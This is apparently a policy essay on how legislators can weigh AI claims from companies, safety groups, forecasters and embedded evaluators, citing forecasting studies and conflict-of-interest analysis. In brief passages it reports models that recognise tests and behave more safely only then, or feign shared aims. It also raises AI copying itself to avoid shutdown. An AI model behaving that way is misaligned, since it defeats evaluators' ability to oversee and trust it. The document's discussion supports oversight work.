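| How capable are AI systems? | Usually a high estimate, which attracts customers and investors | A high estimate, which makes the risks seem urgent | Mostly not |
| How soon will they improve? | Usually soon | Soon | Mostly not |
| How dangerous are they? | Usually a low estimate for their own products | A high estimate | Often |
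| Who should regulate them, and how? | Light rules, or rules that burden competitors more | Strict rules, with a role for outside testers | Partly |

Companies and safety groups may both benefit from exaggerating what AI can do, and a bias they share would not cancel out, even if they disagree about everything else. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes leading AI developers saying that machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. That claim may encourage investors to buy shares and donors to fund safety groups. In a 2021 essay, the technology historian Lee Vinsel called criticism "criti-hype" when it takes promoters' claims at face value and presents them as threats instead of benefits.

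Vinsel's argument implies that people in the field should tend to expect AI progress too early, but on some measures they expected it too late. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2035. The Olympiad's graders gave a Google DeepMind system a gold-medal score in July 2025.

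Those graders had no need to impress AI investors, so this is good evidence that the forecasts were too cautious. But mathematics problems have answers that people can mark, and progress may be slower on messier work. Company leaders have also been years too optimistic, notably about driverless cars. Knowing what people stand to gain from a capability claim is not enough to show whether it is too high, so someone has to test it. A hearing with one company and one safety group would leave out critics who have built their reputations on doubting AI hype, and a legislator should hear from them too for balance.

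The same goes for timing. Predicting an early date for human-level AI helps a company raise money from investors and a nonprofit raise money from donors.

Because companies have products to sell, the question of AI's dangers is where they are most likely to offer reassurance that offsets other people's warnings. But they do not always offer it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control. He expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which would leave the decision to them. A legislator who had invited OpenAI to counter a witness worried about AI's dangers could have heard warnings from both.

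Safety groups also differ in how strongly they oppose the AI companies. Some people in the field complain that the field's largest funder trusts the companies too much and avoids funding groups that would oppose them outright. A legislator who discounted every safety group's view as alarmist would therefore be too harsh on some of them.

Strict regulation can create business for the people who recommend it. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of the three own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that their recommendations could expand the market for what both firms sell.

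Five of the ten priorities ranked as most important match areas that the disclosure links to one firm or the other, including audits of AI companies and permission systems for AI agents. The second most cost-effective priority was to write specifications for top-tier security testing, which is Irregular's business.

That does not make the list wrong. The rankings came from more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and other fields. Many people with nothing to sell would also want AI companies to undergo audits. RAND, the research institute where four of the authors work, gave the disclosure to reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them to look for signs of bias. But Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop used for the rankings. The disclosure also omits Palo Alto Networks, a security company that employs another author.

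Irregular would make a poor opponent for the AI companies at a hearing, because some of them are its customers. It benefits when governments take AI security seriously, but it also benefits from keeping the companies it audits happy. A legislator could expect it to lean towards more auditing in general and towards leniency when it assesses a client.

### When argument brings out the truth

Economists have studied when a decision-maker can rely on people with something to gain. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed a case in which interested parties can withhold information but cannot lie, for example because others can check what they say.

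A legislator can sometimes learn the truth from a single biased source. Suppose the legislator knows that a company has run ten safety tests on its new model, and the company can publish the number it passed or say nothing. A company that passed all ten will publish. The legislator can then infer that a silent company passed nine at most, so a company that passed nine will also publish, to avoid being mistaken for one that did worse. The same reasoning applies to a company that passed eight, and so on down, until silence means that the model failed every test. The legislator can work this out without an opposing witness, knowing only that the tests took place and that the company wanted to pass them.

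Legislators often don't know what to ask. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between parties can make up for this ignorance if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever one party misleads legislators, another must have a reason to correct it and the facts to do so. If a safety group knows about the failed tests, it will publish them, and even a naive legislator will make the same decision as they would with full information.

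In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave another reason to use people who favour one side: they can be cheaper to motivate. Suppose a legislature wants to know whether to tighten or loosen its AI rules. Looking for evidence in one direction costs an investigator $100,000 and has a 40% chance of finding any. The legislature cannot see how hard anyone has looked, so it pays a bonus only if the evidence changes the rules. If it receives evidence on both sides, or on neither, it leaves the rules alone.

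A neutral investigator who searches for evidence on one side has a 40% chance of earning the bonus. Searching the other side as well raises the chance only to 48%, because an investigator who finds evidence on both sides leaves the rules unchanged and earns no bonus. The bonus has to be $1.25 million to make the second search worthwhile, so the legislature pays $600,000 on average. If it hires two advocates instead, and pays each only if their own side wins, each has a 24% chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $417,000 is enough to make each one search, and the legislature pays the two a total of $200,000 on average. The neutral investigator also has an incentive to hide evidence, because reporting evidence on both sides would lose them the bonus they could earn by reporting only one.

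The case for hearing opposed interests is stronger than the averaging argument suggests, because advocates may uncover facts that nobody else would have looked for. But this benefit depends on conditions that disputes about AI often don't meet.

One condition for opposing conflicts of interest to cancel out is that others can verify the claims. Anyone with access to a model can check whether it fails a particular test, but a claim about what AI will do in 2035 can't be checked now. A company and a safety group can therefore each keep repeating their forecasts without either proving the other wrong.

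Access is a bigger problem, because a safety group can't publish a failed test it has never heard of. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by company scientists and academics, points out that much of the data on how far AI is taking over AI research will exist only inside the companies. Existing rules either do not adequately cover such internal uses or do not specify what companies must report. Legislators therefore cannot tell what is missing, and they can infer little when a company reports nothing. If a law listed the results that every company had to report, a missing result would look suspicious even if no safety group pointed it out.

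A safety group's failure to find a flaw is also less reassuring when the group lacks full access. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and a group with full access would find the flaw 40% of the time. If the group looks and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 38%. If the group has only the public version and would find the flaw 10% of the time, the chance falls to only about 47%.

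The two sides also need comparable resources, but theirs are far from equal. In 2021 alone, companies spent roughly a thousand times as much on AI as the largest funder of AI safety work has given to that work since 2017. Most of the companies' money paid for products rather than arguments, but it also paid for the computers and staff needed to produce evidence. Rival AI companies could afford to investigate one another, and each would gain if customers distrusted the others. But they lack access to each other's records and share an interest in not frightening the public about AI in general.

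### Disagreement without a commercial stake

Experts would probably still disagree even if legislators could remove every commercial interest. The best evidence is a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output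 below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise the other person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

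| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The odds implied by the concerned group's median were about 333 times those of the sceptics at the start and about 208 times at the end. The arguments may have caused only part of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

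Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

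Company money is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no obvious reason to want a low estimate, though some of the concerned participants had careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, paid for the study, suggested some of the concerned participants and recommended reading for the sceptics. If its involvement had biased the result, the sceptics would probably have moved towards its view, but they barely moved.

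The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. The lack of change in their views may be normal for this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said their beliefs had changed. Another 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that personality may play a part. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, for example, which may mean they were more conscientious. Social ties probably matter too, because one of the things participants expected to sway them most was seeing their peers change their minds.

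A legislator who wanted a midpoint between these two groups' forecasts would have to choose how to average them. Averaging the final medians as percentages gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, while averaging them in log-odds gives 1.7%. Neither is a neutral compromise, and the choice between them could easily determine the policy.

Legislators can learn more from such a study by asking what evidence would change both groups' minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was to ask whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This reduction is small, but it would come from a test that both groups had agreed on before they knew the result. *Belief updating in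 AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the project.

### When opponents agree

Agreement between people with opposed interests can be strong evidence. Chan and colleagues' paper seems to be an example. Its 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It lists another author, Dawn Song, only as a Berkeley academic, but *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. The authors wrote in a personal capacity.

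They argue that AI could soon cause an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress happen within months. AI systems would do more and more of the research needed to build better ones, which would then do it even faster. Once AI could match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, a single company might have the equivalent of millions of them.

But good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, r. Progress keeps accelerating while r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, even after AI has taken over all the research. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those figures held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments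 might prevent an explosion.

How much the authors' agreement adds depends on the claim. Suppose a company scientist would say AI is dangerous 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, because the claim could harm the company. The ratio is 6 in Goldman's terms. A safety researcher might say so 95% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false, for a ratio of about 1.6. If they formed their opinions separately, a listener who started at even odds should be about 90% confident that AI is dangerous after hearing both. The company scientist alone would have moved the listener to 86%, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the person speaking against their own interest.

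Now suppose the claim is that AI will soon be enormously capable. That claim suits them both, so each has a ratio of 1.6, and their agreement moves the listener only to about 71%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the paper's authority is weakest on its central prediction of rapid progress. Readers should judge that prediction mainly by the data and the reasoning.

The authors did not form their opinions separately either. Some of their evidence that AI is automating AI research comes from figures the companies published about themselves, such as Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026.

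People also chose whether to take part in the paper. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed fears of extinction, did not. The paper shows that some company scientists and some academics agree, but not how many of their colleagues do. The forecasting study is better evidence on this point, because its organisers picked people for their disagreement and both groups still expected powerful AI by 2100.

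The company scientists' support for regulation is more informative. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting, outside audits and limits on how quickly AI capabilities can increase. The strictest reporting and auditing requirements would apply to the most advanced companies, including Pachocki's employer, OpenAI, and Clark's employer, Anthropic. The two men risked little by supporting audits, because both companies had already agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. Limits on the pace of development could hurt their employers much more, so the company scientists' support for those limits deserves the most weight.

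## Whether disinterested outsiders know enough to help

Outsiders know less about frontier AI than insiders do, but whether they know enough to help depends on what legislators ask them to do. Judging the risks of AI involves at least five tasks.

| Task | A typical question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a system | What does this model do when someone asks for help with a cyberattack? | Use of the model, which means the company's permission if it is unreleased |
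| Designing a test | How could anyone tell whether the model makes a novice hacker more dangerous? | Knowledge of hacking and of how to run experiments |
| Checking an argument | Does the company's evidence show that the model is safe? | The evidence in writing, and enough background to follow it |
| Forecasting | Will AI be able to do a week of research unaided by 2028? | Past data, practice, and feedback on earlier forecasts |
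| Judging effects on society | What will chatbots do to schools? | Knowledge of schools, and data on how pupils use chatbots |

### Doing the work and understanding it

None of these tasks requires the ability to build a frontier model, which few outsiders have. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with practitioners well enough to follow and question their reasoning. People acquire interactional expertise mainly through long conversation with practitioners.

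Collins tested this on himself. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. In a test that Nature reported in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same written questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

Outsiders used this kind of expertise effectively during the AIDS epidemic. In the late 1980s, American activists learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials, and the researchers adopted some of their proposals. The activists also knew things the researchers did not, for example that patients were sharing their pills so that nobody would get only the placebo. Many of the activists were ill, so they were hardly disinterested, but they were able to help without being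 laboratory scientists.

Interactional expertise can make up for a lack of technical skill but not for a lack of private information. The people best placed to teach outsiders about frontier AI are company employees, and an outsider who acquires this expertise by talking to them for years may also pick up their opinions. A council's technical adviser should therefore learn from staff at several companies and from their critics.

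### Describing and testing AI systems

Anyone can use a released system and describe how it behaves. Ordinary users discovered that Bing Chat made threats. Academics have also found less obvious faults. Companies train their models not to insult demographic groups, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models still showed subtler prejudice. One of these, by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), required access to the models but no confidential company information. The researchers gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, and the models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

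Outsiders can also test what insiders take for granted. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time. Companies often cite programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them. The experiment was small and the tools it covered are now out of date, but it showed that these impressions can be wrong about whether AI speeds programmers up or slows them down.

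Designing a good safety test takes skill, and people outside AI companies can have that skill too. Casper and colleagues describe a review by Ren and colleagues (2024) of tests meant to measure whether models are harmless. Many of the tests mostly measured general ability, so a company could improve its safety score just by releasing a more capable model. Outsiders could discover this problem from the scores alone.

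Outsiders are at a disadvantage when they want to test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards switched off. They can also misread a test that someone else ran, as many did with OpenAI's score on FrontierMath before they knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

### Checking an argument

A mistake in a survey of AI experts shows how much outsiders can do with published evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) presented the first results from 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

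But the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on an online forum, quoted this wording from page 104 of the report. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still have answered 23%, expecting a minority of colleagues to disagree. The blogger titotal then explained the error in full, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

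The critics needed to read carefully and understand probability, and they needed the institute to publish its questions. If a company doesn't publish a safety test, an outsider can judge whether the company's conclusion would follow from the result, but not whether the test was any good.

### Superforecasters and AI specialists

Forecasting is the task for which the most scores exist. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared specialists with superforecasters. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. From June to October they worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and competed for prizes for persuasive reasoning. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

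| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The institute counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

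There were only about 30 AI specialists, and they may not have been typical. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of all the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually worried about catastrophe.

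People also find it hard to put numbers on very small chances. In a separate survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected tournament participants to be less sensitive to the wording but could not say how much less.

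The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. The participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, which would support the superforecasters' view if the skill reflected good judgment. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

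Not all skilled forecasters think the risk is low. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the definitions probably do not explain the whole difference.

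### How the two groups scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by September 2025. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four of the questions asked about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened on these four questions, and the specialists 24.6%.

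In Goldman's terms, each of the four results favours the specialists by a ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the specialists understood AI better. But language models improved much faster than people expected, and that one surprise probably explains all four results. If so, the combined ratio is closer to 3.

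Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than a formula anyone could have used to extend the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

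Some of the error about AI came from forecasters' lack of access to private information. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament, but did not announce it until the following March. The model scored 86% on the general-knowledge test, while the best published result at the end of the tournament was about 75%. Staff at OpenAI could have known that outside forecasts were already out of date. Private information explains less of the error about the Olympiad, because no company had a model in 2022 that could have won a gold medal.

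An earlier contest produced a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts did even worse than the forecasters, but the sentence it quotes in support says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected.

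Steinhardt's success suggests that studying AI helps even without a job at a frontier company. A comparison in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suggests the same. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had forecast how quickly computing power would become cheaper. Her forecast was wrong, but closer to the truth than the superforecasters'.

### The 2026 expert panel

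The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel also includes about 60 superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters gave the same probability and expected it in 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI system would have to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues.

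Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about AGI since the tournament, when they gave it only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. The definitions and the people differ, but the shift is large. That shift affects how much weight their low extinction estimates deserve, because those estimates depended partly on AGI being unlikely. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070.

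The same superforecasters would still have been less worried than the AI specialists, who put the risk at 2% overall and 6% if AGI arrived by 2070. Different expectations about AI progress therefore explain only part of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration, both sides expected powerful AI but still disagreed about the danger.

On questions that resolve quickly, the panel has been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented on the article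 that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026.

A second result supports the same conclusion. METR measures how long a software task can be, in working time for a skilled person, for an AI system to still complete it 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey closed.

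Some outside forecasters also have something to lose. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected to the institute's account of when superforecasters thought AI would overtake them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report was more nuanced than the summary. That may be correct, but customers would have less reason to pay for superforecasters if AI could do the job.

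### How insiders' forecasts turned out

Insiders, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the 90% forecast had not come true. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast more generously, as applying only to Anthropic, and still doubted that it had come true.

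A year after Amodei's forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it more favorably. The blogger had saved Amodei's words expecting to laugh at them, but now thought that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, though he offered no data. Anthropic itself reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast.

Amodei was therefore probably wrong about the date but right about the direction, and he came closer than people who had dismissed the idea. But he never said whether he meant lines of code or useful work, or whose code he was counting, so nobody can settle whether he was right. He had better information than almost anyone, and he erred in the way that would help Anthropic attract customers and investors. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, made the bolder prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single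 human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates it "mostly false".

Former insiders have made more detailed forecasts. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent within a single year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and concluded that the pace of measurable progress was about 65% of what the scenario predicted.

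The result depends on how the forecasters averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions, but the forecasters preferred to average by category, which gave a less flattering 58% to 66%. They also admitted, in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR's experiment had not yet come out. When the blog Second Thoughts examined their grades, one forecaster pointed out that it had misread a score of 80%, which combined predictions about companies' revenue with predictions about their value. Both exchanges were possible because the group had published its predictions and grades.

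Kokotajlo made his most admired forecast as an outsider in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, when he described how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, although US limits on chip exports to China came two years earlier than he expected and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted never came. This praise comes from someone who wrote *AI 2027* with him, but readers can compare his 2021 post with what happened.

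Another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an outsider, rates three of his main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the tasks and judged the results. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. OpenAI's claim may be true, but it is harder to check than a forecast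 that outsiders can score, so it is much weaker evidence.

Forecasters do not always grade themselves generously. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts. Who grades a forecast matters less than whether the forecaster fixed its terms in advance and whether anyone else can see the evidence. *AI 2027* largely meets both conditions, but Amodei did not fix the terms of his forecast in advance, and outsiders cannot see the evidence behind OpenAI's announcement.

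### What track records cannot show

These scores are little help in judging who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk.

Waiting for more results will hardly help a listener decide which group to trust, because both expect no catastrophe for years. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI specialists put it at 0.35%. If 2030 passes without one, that result favours the superforecasters by a ratio of 99.99 ÷ 99.65, or about 1.003. A listener who trusted the groups equally would move from 50% to 50.1% confidence in the superforecasters. Even if no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the listener would reach only about 53%.

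A long run without accidents can mislead engineers as well as forecasters. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth, in 1986. The successful flights had encouraged managers to neglect warnings.

The records also provide little evidence about the value of private information, because an AI specialist is not necessarily an insider. The tournament classified people by their publications and careers, not by whether they had seen unreleased models. On the institute's panel, only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry, but with so few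 frontier staff, that finding cannot show that inside knowledge is useless.

### Judging effects on society

AI companies often lack expertise in how AI affects people. Casper and colleagues give the example of fairness in India, where caste, religion and 22 official languages divide people in ways that a Western researcher might not think to test for. A teacher in Delhi may notice harms that AI companies aren't looking for. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Birhane and colleagues (2022) of 100 influential machine learning papers, which overwhelmingly emphasised performance over ethical principles and users' rights.

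Outsiders still need the companies' usage data. Companies could release figures without naming anyone, so this lack of data is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge about schools.

Large surveys of outside experts can look more informative than they are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The tournament's AI specialists gave a figure of only 0.35%, but the tournament counted only the death of more than a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe. The MIT survey also counted losses of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so a legislator should read the definition before quoting the percentage. Nobody has scored the survey's answers for accuracy.

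### Which tasks need an insider

Outsiders know enough to do much of this work. They can describe a released system, design a test and check a published argument about as well as insiders can, and they have less reason to stop when the answer is awkward. They usually know more than the companies about schools, courts and labour markets. For these tasks, legislators should look for outsiders first and ask the companies for usage data.

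Outsiders, however skilled, don't know enough about unreleased models and unreported incidents to help unless the company publishes the results or gives evaluators access.

For AI progress over the next year or two, a legislator should use the median of many outsiders' forecasts and assume that progress will probably be somewhat faster than that. Insiders' forecasts are also useful if the insiders state in advance what would prove them wrong. Neither group has a record that justifies deferring to its estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century.

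## Giving independent evaluators access to companies

Embedded evaluators study unreleased models, training records and incidents inside a company without becoming its employees. They are meant to keep legislators from having to choose between a biased insider and an outsider who has seen less. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

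Access to companies matters more than it used to because testing a model from outside has become less reliable. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warned in May that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave more safely during the test. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell a safe model from one that behaves well only in tests. Evidence from inside the company, such as how it trained the model and what the model did during internal use, is harder for the model to fake.

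### Four requirements

Anthropic announced its first agreement of this kind with METR on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company set four requirements for embedded evaluators:

- Expertise, including knowledge of how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
- Independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.
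- Access that extends to training and safeguards.
- Freedom to publish.

Each requirement makes at least one of the others harder to meet. Many people with the right expertise gained it while working at an AI company that also gave them shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that excluding all such people could leave too few qualified auditors.

Access to confidential information can limit what evaluators are free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* explains that the details an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be ones the company considers trade secrets. An evaluator who has studied a company's training methods may have to argue with the company over every paragraph of a report, which someone who has seen nothing confidential would not have to do.

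The conditions companies place on access can also limit evaluators' expertise. Apollo Research argues that evaluators become good at detecting deception by studying models from several companies, but the companies fear that they will carry secrets to competitors. In October, the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because of the risk of leaks, though it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong need. METR also keeps its Anthropic team's work hidden, even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with fewer colleagues to consult.

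Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, too, need to keep some things secret, including some test questions. Otherwise the company could train its model on them, which is why OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems made its score less convincing.

The conflict between access and independence is the hardest to resolve, because a company that voluntarily grants access can also withdraw it. Anthropic rules out operational dependence, but its evaluators work in its offices and on its computers, and could do little of this work if it asked them to leave. Evaluators therefore have a stake in keeping their access, even if they own no shares and receive no fee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

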